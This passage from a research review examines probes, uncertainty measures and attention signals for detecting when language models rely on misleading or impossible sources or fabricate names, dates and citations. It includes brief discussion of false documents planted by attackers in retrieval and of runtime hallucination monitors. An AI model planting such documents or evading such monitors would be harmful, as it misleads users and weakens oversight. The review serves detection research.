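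These increases are relative, so if 20 percent of answers were wrong when the sources matched, a 70 percent increase would bring this to 34 percent. They are also correlations. The researchers used the probe to decide which source a model had relied on, so the probe's mistakes affect the results. Many answers were wrong even though the probe pointed to the right source, and a check for mismatches would miss those errors.

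### Confident mistakes from misleading documents

A misleading document can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, so uncertainty is not a reliable warning sign. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was. Without any context, it gave the outdated answer Joe Biden. When told in the prompt that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him and gave its chosen tokens higher raw scores than before.

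Their main measure of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, uses the raw scores a₁ to a_K of the K most likely next tokens:

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

With K = 2 and scores of 14 and 4, uncertainty is 2/20, or 0.10. If a document raises the scores to 29 and 9, uncertainty falls to 0.05. The formula treats high scores as strong evidence, and a false statement that names an answer can raise the scores as easily as a true one.

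To test this more widely, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write misleading passages for questions from two datasets, and sampled 15 answers per question from three models. They looked at questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with a misleading one. The model's uncertainty tended to stay low or fall on these questions, when it should have risen. The prompt may partly explain this, because when it included sources, it told the models to answer only from them.

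They then trained a logistic regression probe on the average activations of each answer's most or least uncertain tokens to predict whether the answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76, which was 0.12 to 0.14 above the best of three baselines that used only the model's probabilities or its own judgement of its answer. The difference was −0.01 to +0.01 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and −0.01 to +0.08 on mathematics.

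Most of the gain on TruthfulQA seems to come from reading activations rather than from choosing tokens by uncertainty. A probe that always read the last token did better in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The averaging probe also had an advantage, because Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing tokens and reported the best. More importantly, none of these scores come from the questions with misleading passages, so the study shows that misleading documents can make uncertainty measures fail, but not that the probe catches the resulting mistakes.

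A provenance probe would not catch them either. On the "Oliver Trump" prompt, a perfect probe would correctly attribute the answer to the document but would not show that the document is false. In the customer retention thread, it would give the analyst's impossible 49 percent and the sound 82 percent the same label. Telling them apart requires a signal that tracks whether the model represents a source as unreliable.

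## Detecting whether the model registers that a source is unreliable

Pradhan and Goley, who wrote the customer retention thread, looked for such a signal in two models. They found one for whether a source's method suited the task. But when a model had several sources to weigh, they found no general signal for whether a source's numbers were possible.

### Earlier work on which sources models believe

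Most earlier research on this question looked only at models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as Llama-2 and GPT-4 a yes-or-no question with two web passages that disagreed, and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone to a passage had little effect on how often the model agreed with it, and sometimes reduced agreement. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question increased agreement substantially. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, found that models relied too heavily on a supplied document whether it was right or wrong.

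Newer studies show that the name attached to a claim also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but repeating one social media user's claim reversed the preference for a government source. Asking a model which sources it trusts is unreliable, because the models' stated preferences significantly contradicted their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that preferences for particular sources can completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to remove these preferences.

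These studies mostly vary who the source is, while Pradhan and Goley's thread varies how a source presents its evidence and whether that evidence is possible.

### A thread with one doubtful source

The thread imitates a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party such as a customer each give an estimate. The senior colleague then asks an AI assistant for its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley wrote three versions of the thread, about customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The analyst presents the evidence in one of six ways, shown here for a retention estimate of 75 percent.

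| Presentation | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A model of customer losses gives about 75 percent |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, corrected for testing several customer segments |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 78 percent |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
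| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical jargon that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with a statistic | The same jargon, with a measure of fit of 0.89 |

The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, which is impossible with only 2,400 customers. The standard error of a rate p measured on n customers is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, this is about 0.0088. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent and is 3.5 points wide. Measuring retention as precisely as the analyst claims would take about 8 million customers.

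The flaw in the advertising thread is harder to spot. The analyst compares 14 regional markets, seven with the campaign and seven without, and reports a p-value of 0.00003. In this kind of test, the p-value is the share of all possible ways to divide the markets that would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14 markets, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

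In the disease thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley estimate that noise in both measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75. But they note that published correlations reach about 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as implausible than impossible.

### How far the analyst moved the estimate

Pradhan and Goley measured a model's reliance on the analyst with the Source Preference Index:

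SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's number. In the retention example, the analyst claimed 49 percent, the other sources averaged about 82, and the midpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was 53.5, so the index is (53.5 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.86.

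The models tested were three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When the analyst was the only dissenter, bare claims and unsuitable jargon had little influence. A sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by 0.018, and giving the senior colleague a higher apparent rank had no measurable effect.

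Compared with the same method without statistics, adding impossible statistics increased influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. The models gave valid and impossible statistics similar weight whether or not they reasoned before answering.

The 74 percent figure averages over three different situations. The next table shows how often models named the specific flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, and how often their reasoning questioned the statistic in the thread, both as ranges across models. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over the six models. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25 percent.

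| Thread | Named the flaw in isolation | Questioned it in the thread | Influence, no statistics | Influence, impossible statistics | Influence, valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 95–100% | 12–29% | 42% | 47% | 60% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 1–5% | 64% | 79% | 77% |
| Disease | 20–97% | 1–6% | 65% | 79% | 74% |

Models did discount the analyst's flawed statistics in the retention thread, where the flaw is easiest to see. Opus and Sonnet gave the analyst no more influence with the impossible interval than with no statistics. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, Opus chose the analyst in 94 percent of retention threads without statistics, but in only 52 percent of those with the impossible interval. Opus therefore reacted to the flaw, but 52 percent is still a poor result for a model that spots the flaw every time in isolation.

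In the advertising thread, the models gave the impossible p-value full credit, and they also rarely recognized the problem on its own. This looks more like missing knowledge than a failure to apply it.

The disease thread is the best evidence that models can fail to act on flaws they are able to detect. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75 percent of isolated reviews, while GPT-5.4 named it in 20 percent. Inside the thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible almost never questioned the correlation, and all six gave the analyst more influence when the figure was implausible than when it was valid.

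The isolated test changed two things at once. It removed the other sources, and it told the model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems. With those instructions, all six models criticized every valid claim too. Criticism alone therefore doesn't distinguish flawed claims from valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

### Asking the model to check

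If the instructions explain the gap, similar instructions in the thread should close it. Pradhan and Goley tried a general request to think critically, a request to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and a checklist of the kinds of error to look for. The general request had little effect. The next table shows the Source Preference Index with and without the checklist when the analyst was the only dissenter.

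| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted impossible statistics clearly less, but they also trusted valid ones less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism.

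That description is too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. In Opus, the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. But the checklist requires someone to know what kind of error to expect, and it made Qwen and OLMo trust the impossible numbers more. The request to verify the statistics is more realistic, but it widened the gap substantially only in Opus.

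Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgement from greater caution. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used it to study how seven models respond when users challenge their answers. They measured discrimination as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, F is the share of wrong ones it accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that accepts 84 percent of valid corrections and 16 percent of wrong ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If an instruction lowers these rates to 50 and 2.3 percent, d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 again. The model now accepts far fewer wrong challenges but has become no better at telling them from valid ones.

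An instruction to revise answers only on checkable evidence mostly had this kind of effect, and it improved discrimination in only one model. Four of the seven models became worse at discriminating when given citations they could not look up. Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well, so newer models might also do better in the workplace thread, although user pressure is a different test.

### A signal for method but not for numbers

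To test what the models represent, Pradhan and Goley trained difference-of-means probes on Qwen and OLMo, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. They labeled each example by how they had written the analyst's message, not by how the model responded. They trained each probe on one thread topic and tested it on another, so memorizing the wording of the retention message would not help a probe classify the advertising message. The table gives the average AUROC at layer 8 of 64, which they chose because the signal for method transferred best there.

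| What the probe had to tell apart | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable and sound methods, both with statistics | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Unsuitable and sound methods, both without statistics | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Statistics present and absent, sound method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Impossible and valid statistics, same method | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The signal for method could simply reflect length, since the messages with unsuitable methods were shorter. Removing the direction associated with length lowered OLMo's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79, so length accounts for only part of the signal. Shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because the unsuitable messages had at most 17 percent of their words in common across topics. The amount of jargon doesn't explain the result either, because sound methods contained less jargon than unsuitable ones in two topics and more in the third. A classifier using only jargon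 density therefore often ranked the messages backwards.

The probe may be detecting whether the technical terms fit the kind of study, as Pradhan and Goley suggest. But each topic has only one basic sound method and one unsuitable one, which is limited evidence that the signal is general. Transfer from disease to retention was also weak in Qwen, at 0.58.

Probes for whether the numbers were valid transferred at near-chance levels, averaging no more than 0.60 at any layer of either model. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, although Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that a nonlinear signal too weak for their tests to detect could remain. A probe trained and tested only on retention threads reached 0.995 in OLMo, so the activations there do differ between valid and impossible numbers. But the impossible message in those threads also has extra decimal places and an added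 p-value, and the probe could be detecting these rather than a representation that something is wrong.

The signal for method weakened as the models reasoned. AUROC had fallen to 0.64 in Qwen and 0.71 in OLMo by the first token after the chain of thought. A monitor should therefore read this signal at the end of the prompt.

### When a probe points the wrong way

The numbers were easier to classify when the model saw the analyst's claim alone. Pradhan and Goley report average separability scores of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 in the full thread. Separability is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks every case backwards gets a perfect score.

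Several probes ranked claims in reverse when tested on a new topic. One trained on isolated disease claims gave every impossible retention claim a lower score than every valid one, for an AUROC of 0.00 and a separability of 1.00. Probes transferred in the right direction between retention and advertising, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 1.00. The reversal may have occurred because the probes tracked the size of the numbers. The impossible statistics in retention and advertising are too small (a narrow interval or a tiny p-value), while the correlation in the disease thread is too large.

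Backwards probe scores are easy to reverse once identified, but identifying them in a live monitor would require labelled examples from each topic. Without reversals, the average AUROC over the six pairs of topics is about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo, slightly worse than guessing. The isolated claims therefore contain a usable signal for a particular kind of error, but these results do not support using a single probe to detect impossible statistics in general.

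### How the analyst's wording affects the answer

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley also ran a kind of activation patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the words presenting the analyst's evidence, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations at one layer for one group of words, and measured how much of the original estimate returned:

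ρ = (restored − corrupted)/(original − corrupted)

They applied this to the expected first digit of the estimate. If the expected digit were 5 originally, 8 with the noise and 6 after the repair, ρ would be (6 − 8)/(5 − 8) = 0.67, meaning that the repair had undone two thirds of the noise's effect.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's words had a large effect in the lower layers. Around layer 50, the position where the model writes its estimate became more important. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, which suggests that Qwen processed the two similarly. A separate analysis found components that countered the analyst's influence when the method was unsuitable, but none that did so when impossible statistics replaced valid ones. This analysis measured only direct effects on the output, so it could have missed an indirect correction. In both analyses, the model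 had to answer without reasoning first.

The analyst's wording mattered most when nobody else agreed with the analyst, and its causal importance fell close to zero when a majority did. Pradhan and Goley describe this as consensus reducing the influence of presentation. Part of the drop is probably arithmetic, since changing how one source presents its evidence can't move the estimate far if other sources already give similar numbers. Either way, a polished fabrication has the most influence when it contradicts every other source. The drop also appeared in OLMo, but it was smaller, and Pradhan and Goley traced only the retention thread there.

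### Other signs of credibility in activations

A source's reputation may be easier to detect with a probe. *Brand-as-Memory* tested a vision-language model on news articles that differed only in the name of the outlet. A simple probe separated high- from low-credibility outlets perfectly even at layer 1, but this was a shortcut, because the same kind of probe could also learn random labels attached to the names. Another probe predicted the model's own credibility scores for outlets absent from the training data. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79 percent of the variation in those scores. Copying activations between articles began to change the model's judgement at the same layer.

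This probe predicts how credible the model rates an outlet, so it reproduces the model's mistakes. The model's scores largely agreed with professional ratings of the eight outlets, but it overrated the *Daily Mail*. Such a probe would also fail to flag a weak article from a respected outlet. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) examines a related property by training probes on narratives labelled high or low in trustworthiness, which may also depend more on the impression a text makes than on whether its claims are true.

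Another approach is to look for a document with unusual influence. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that the model's attention normally spreads across the relevant documents, but concentrates on a false document planted by an attacker. This could help detect attacks, but attention might also concentrate on an accurate document if it is the only one that contains the answer.

### Checking each source separately

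These results suggest that a probe trained to detect unreliable sources would mostly learn to recognize unsuitable methods. It might flag a clumsy analyst who uses the wrong jargon but miss one who describes a sound method and invents the results. Nobody has shown this on live traffic. The evidence comes from two models and a fixed four-source thread, so longer or less orderly collections of documents could give different results.

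Having the model review each source separately before it sees them together is worth testing. When the models saw each source alone, they were much better at naming two of the three flaws, and their activations separated valid from impossible numbers more clearly. This review would still miss the advertising flaw. The test would also need to include many valid claims and measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, because otherwise a reviewer that criticizes everything would score very well. For errors such as the narrow interval, the probe would also need to outperform a short program that recalculates the interval from the sample size.

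Some systems already check sources outside the model's main computation. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes one that screens documents before the model writes its answer, combining fact verification, signs of deliberate tampering and consistency between documents into one score. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each document separately and determines with 93 percent accuracy whether the documents disagree about it. In the retention thread, this comparison could show that the analyst contradicts the other sources, but not who is right.

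Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score each document's credibility by its similarity to the others, which improved models' answers on most of their tests. They acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. It would also have trouble distinguishing an honest analyst who is the only one to get the retention rate right from one who made the numbers up, because both disagree equally with the other sources.

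## Flagging fabricated facts as they are written

Comparing sources can't catch a fact that appears in none of them, such as the made-up industry survey in the retention summary. A monitor for this kind of error has to work from the summary itself, preferably while the model is still writing it, as the probe by Obeso and colleagues does.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

The usual way to check a long answer is to have a language model split it into claims and search for evidence on each. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. The claims are also reworded, so they don't correspond to specific tokens in the answer. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations). An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination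 Detection for Large Language Models* targets entities for the same reason.

The researchers started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and added about ten times as many on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to fabricate some. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted unverifiable entities as fabricated. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so they discarded any extract that didn't match the answer word for word.

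The labels are useful but noisy. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unaltered entities. All the errors it missed were ones it had not extracted for checking.

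The false alarms are the bigger problem. If one entity in five were fabricated and these rates held, about 44 percent of the entities labelled as fabricated would be sound. Claude was also instructed to be sceptical of obscure, highly specific claims, so a probe trained on its labels may partly learn to flag obscurity. The tests on long text are scored against the same kind of labels, so a high AUROC there shows agreement with Claude, not necessarily with the facts. Relabelling some of the test answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two annotators may make the same mistakes.

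### Finding the telling token

Each token gets the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity count as correct. Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 2002" when the right year is 2001, and the text splits into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only the last token is wrong, but all four get the label 1. Training on these labels alone would push the probe to give "born" a high score, even though the word also appears before many correct dates.

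Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same penalty for confident mistakes as in logistic regression. The sum over i covers every token. Entity tokens get a weight wᵢ of 10 and other tokens get 1, so that the far more numerous non-entity tokens don't dominate. The sum over s, called the span-max loss, covers entities and uses only the highest token score in each.

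If the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the token penalties before weighting are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11. Nearly all of the total comes from the three tokens that contain no error. The span-max penalty is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the entity. If 2002 were the correct year, the same scores would give a span-max penalty of 2.30, so the probe also learns to give every token in a correct entity a low score.

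The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the token penalties give the probe a steady training signal from every position. Later, the span-max loss lets the probe focus on the token that reveals the error.

Other work supports this focus on particular tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) builds on earlier findings that correctness is easiest to read at the tokens that state the answer. Since models often answer in their first sentence, its method reads the last token of that sentence as an approximation that needs little computation. This wouldn't help a monitor find the one wrong date in a biography containing forty. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when locating errors token by token than when judging a whole response.

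### Comparing the probe with the model's uncertainty

A model's output probabilities are a simpler warning sign. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how unlikely the token it produced was under those probabilities. Both mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model with no uncertainty about the answer may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

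Semantic entropy tries to remove the wording. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures the spread over groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Nice, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Obeso and colleagues had GPT-4.1 put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. To score an entity inside a long text, they cut the text just before the entity and sampled ten short continuations. This method takes a lot of compute, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

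The table shows AUROC for two Llama models. "Token uncertainty" is the better of entropy and perplexity. HealthBench contains medical questions absent from the training data, TriviaQA contains short trivia questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Token uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
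| 70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| 70B, MATH | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| 8B, LongFact | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| 8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| 8B, MATH | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |

On long text, the linear probe beat every uncertainty measure by at least 0.09. At a 10 percent false positive rate on LongFact, the 70B model's probe with adapters caught 72 percent of fabricated entities, compared with 65 percent for the linear probe and 39 percent for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues consider even 72 percent too low for high-stakes use.

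The HealthBench result shows that the probe handles new topics. It doesn't show that its flags would match a different judge's labels, because Claude labelled those answers too. The MATH result is better evidence of generality, since the labels come from known answers and the probe was never trained on mathematics.

Asking a model to check its own answer works much less well when the answer is long. Obeso and colleagues pointed to a sentence in a model's answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped. The activations therefore seem to contain information about long answers that is hard to get by asking the model.

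### How adapters change the monitored model

Adapters improved detection on long text by 0.03 to 0.04 but made the model's answers worse. GPT-4.1 compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B with and without the adapters that Obeso and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and rated the adapted model's answers better only 34 percent of the time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9 percent without the adapters to 67.4 percent with them. The adapter scores in the table above come from this adapted model.

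A different penalty fixes most of the damage. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities q have moved from the original probabilities p:

KL = Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If the original model gives two tokens a 50 percent chance each and the adapted model gives them 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.02. Training minimizes (1 − λ) times the probe's loss plus λ times the average divergence. With λ at 0.5, the divergence was 0.005, compared with 0.105 for adapters trained without a penalty. GPT-4.1 no longer preferred the original model, MMLU accuracy was 71.2 percent, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

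Some of the changes might be welcome. With lightly penalised adapters and a probe on the last layer, Llama-3.3-70B still named the wrong referee for a match, but added that it couldn't confirm the name. Obeso and colleagues found this in only a few examples. Any change complicates an auditor's work, because earlier safety tests were run on a model without the adapters. Having the original model write the answer and then running the adapted copy over the text would avoid this problem, but would require a second pass.

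### Reading another model's text

Earlier probes for invented passages did not generalise well. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which a model writes from supplied material. Each probe was reliable on the task it was trained on but poor on the others. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text also did poorly on errors that models had made.

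Obeso and colleagues had more success with text from other models. They trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and ran it on text that the other four had written. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model. A Mistral probe did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama as on Mistral's own, so developers can reuse expensive labels across models.

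The probe still works on another model's text, even though the reading model has no access to the writing model's uncertainty, so it must rely largely on how well the text matches what the reading model has learned. Two other results fit this explanation. Larger models made better detectors, although they also had larger adapters. Every probe also did worse on text from larger models, which may include correct facts that a smaller reading model has never learned.

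Linear probes trained on long answers transfer to short ones better than the reverse. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. This limits the use of trivia answers as training data, even though they are easier to label. The gap may arise because long answers contain a wider range of fabrications, such as citations and case names that rarely occur in trivia.

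### Estimating risk before the first word

A probe can also read the prompt alone and estimate how likely the model is to get the answer wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, point out a problem with the usual labels for this task. Suppose a model's most likely answer to a question is correct, but seven of ten sampled answers are wrong. A label based on the most likely answer would be 0, although the model usually fails. They use the share of wrong samples instead:

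ŷ = (number of wrong answers)/N

With N = 10, the label here is 0.7. This estimate is correct on average, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has lower variance. It is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.14 in this example. Miftakhova and Zaytsev use these fractions as labels to train an attention probe that reads the tokens of the prompt.

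They tested five models with up to about 9 billion parameters. On SQuAD questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.86 before the model answered, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 for a similar probe that read the answer. Fractional labels accounted for 0.005 to 0.048 of the AUROC before answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the probe's AUROC before answering was 0.59 to 0.75. Question length and the model's own prediction of its confidence did not exceed an AUROC of 0.61 on any dataset, so the probe was not just detecting long questions.

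In one case, on the Natural Questions dataset, the probe given only the prompt scored 0.82 and the one given the answer scored 0.77. Adding the answer can't make the question less informative, so the gap probably reflects how well each probe trained, and small differences elsewhere in the results deserve some caution too.

An early warning lets a system fetch documents or switch to a better model before it starts writing an answer. But it gives only one score per prompt. If a user asks for someone's biography, that score could indicate that errors are likely, but not where.

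### Looking at changes between layers

Some methods look at how an activation changes from one layer to the next. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measures the change between neighbouring layers as

δₗ = 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. The value is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A small neural network combines these values with the activations themselves and with changes from token to token. On TruthfulQA, PoP's AUROC with Llama-3-8B was 0.755, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy based on five samples. It slowed the model by only 1.2 percent, while semantic entropy took about five times as long as ordinary generation.

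The speed advantage is more convincing than the detection advantage. Badu reserved 15 percent of the 817 questions, about 120, for testing, so a difference of 0.014 is well within sampling error. PoP beat ordinary probes by a wide margin, but Badu tried those only at layers 16 and 32 of a 32-layer model, and the last layer is often a poor choice.

A larger comparison found no benefit from measuring changes between layers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods, including one of their own, DRIFT. DRIFT takes the activations at four upper layers of the model, averages each layer's activations over the response, and computes the difference between every pair of layers. They compared it with a probe that receives the activations from three of those layers side by side, and with a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's that uses activations from one layer.

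| Mean AUROC over 12 models | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Layers side by side | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| One layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

This is expected, since a linear probe with access to both layers can already use their difference if it helps. A linear score on the difference, w·(h₂ − h₁), equals w·h₂ − w·h₁. DRIFT also includes angles and distances between layers, which a linear probe can't reproduce, but these evidently added little.

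### Where simple confidence does as well

Output confidence takes almost no extra compute, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway, and it sometimes beats a probe on short answers. Obeso and colleagues found that entropy outperformed the linear probe on TriviaQA for the 8B model, and that semantic entropy was slightly ahead on MATH. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that confidence beat linear probes on TriviaQA in every model they tested with at least 410 million parameters. The probe's main remaining advantage was that its signal is available before the first token.

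Whether a probe beats entropy can depend on the model and the type of probe. On SQuAD, Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that entropy beat a linear probe on the answer's activations for all three Qwen models, scoring 0.70 to the probe's 0.59 on the smallest. On Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.80 and entropy 0.51. Attention probes on the answer's activations beat entropy on every model and dataset they tested, so some of the linear probe's losses are due more to averaging activations than to a weakness of probes in general.

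A model's confidence is most useful for detecting fabrication when a question has one short answer, because uncertainty about the next token then mostly reflects uncertainty about the answer. In a long text, a phrase such as "her collaborators included" has many true continuations, so high entropy there doesn't indicate fabrication. Entropy may also stay low as a model completes a fabricated citation.

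How researchers select questions also affects the results. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This removes the borderline cases, which probably makes detection easier for every method. Roy and colleagues kept those cases and used only 500 questions, and both confidence and probes did much worse in their tests.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.51 on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, which is no better than guessing. But the answers came from the dataset, not the model, so the model's probabilities also reflected how natural the wording was.

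### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Four of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined put a correct and a false answer into the prompt, which lets a detector exploit differences in wording. On one, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. DRIFT scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. High scores on such datasets are therefore poor evidence that a probe would work on text as a model generates it.

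The DRIFT probes also transferred badly. One trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that dataset and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. This looks much worse than the transfer from LongFact to HealthBench. However, the HaluBench probe had only 400 training examples, while Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers and used one labelling method throughout.

The disagreement is sharpest on RAGTruth, which counts a statement as hallucinated if the supplied documents don't support it, even if it is true. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found nearly all methods close to chance and called it an unsolved benchmark for probes, although one of their methods, which compares activations across ten sampled answers, reached 0.78. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reported 0.88 to 0.89 with a linear probe on a separate model that reads the text. A model with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one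 nearly five times its size.

The size of the training set probably explains part of the gap, since DRIFT had only 400 examples for learning weights for 49,164 numbers per answer on Llama-3.3-70B. It is also still unclear how useful a probe like the newer one would be in practice, because its F1 dropped to about 0.40 for two text-writing models that hallucinated in only about 10 percent of cases.

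### False relations between real entities

The method of Obeso and colleagues is limited because many errors connect real entities in a false way, and more training data of the same kind would not fix this. For example, one phrase in their data says that opposition from Senator Henry Jackson kept the US Senate from ratifying something. Jackson and the Senate are both real, so even if the claim is false, neither name is fabricated.

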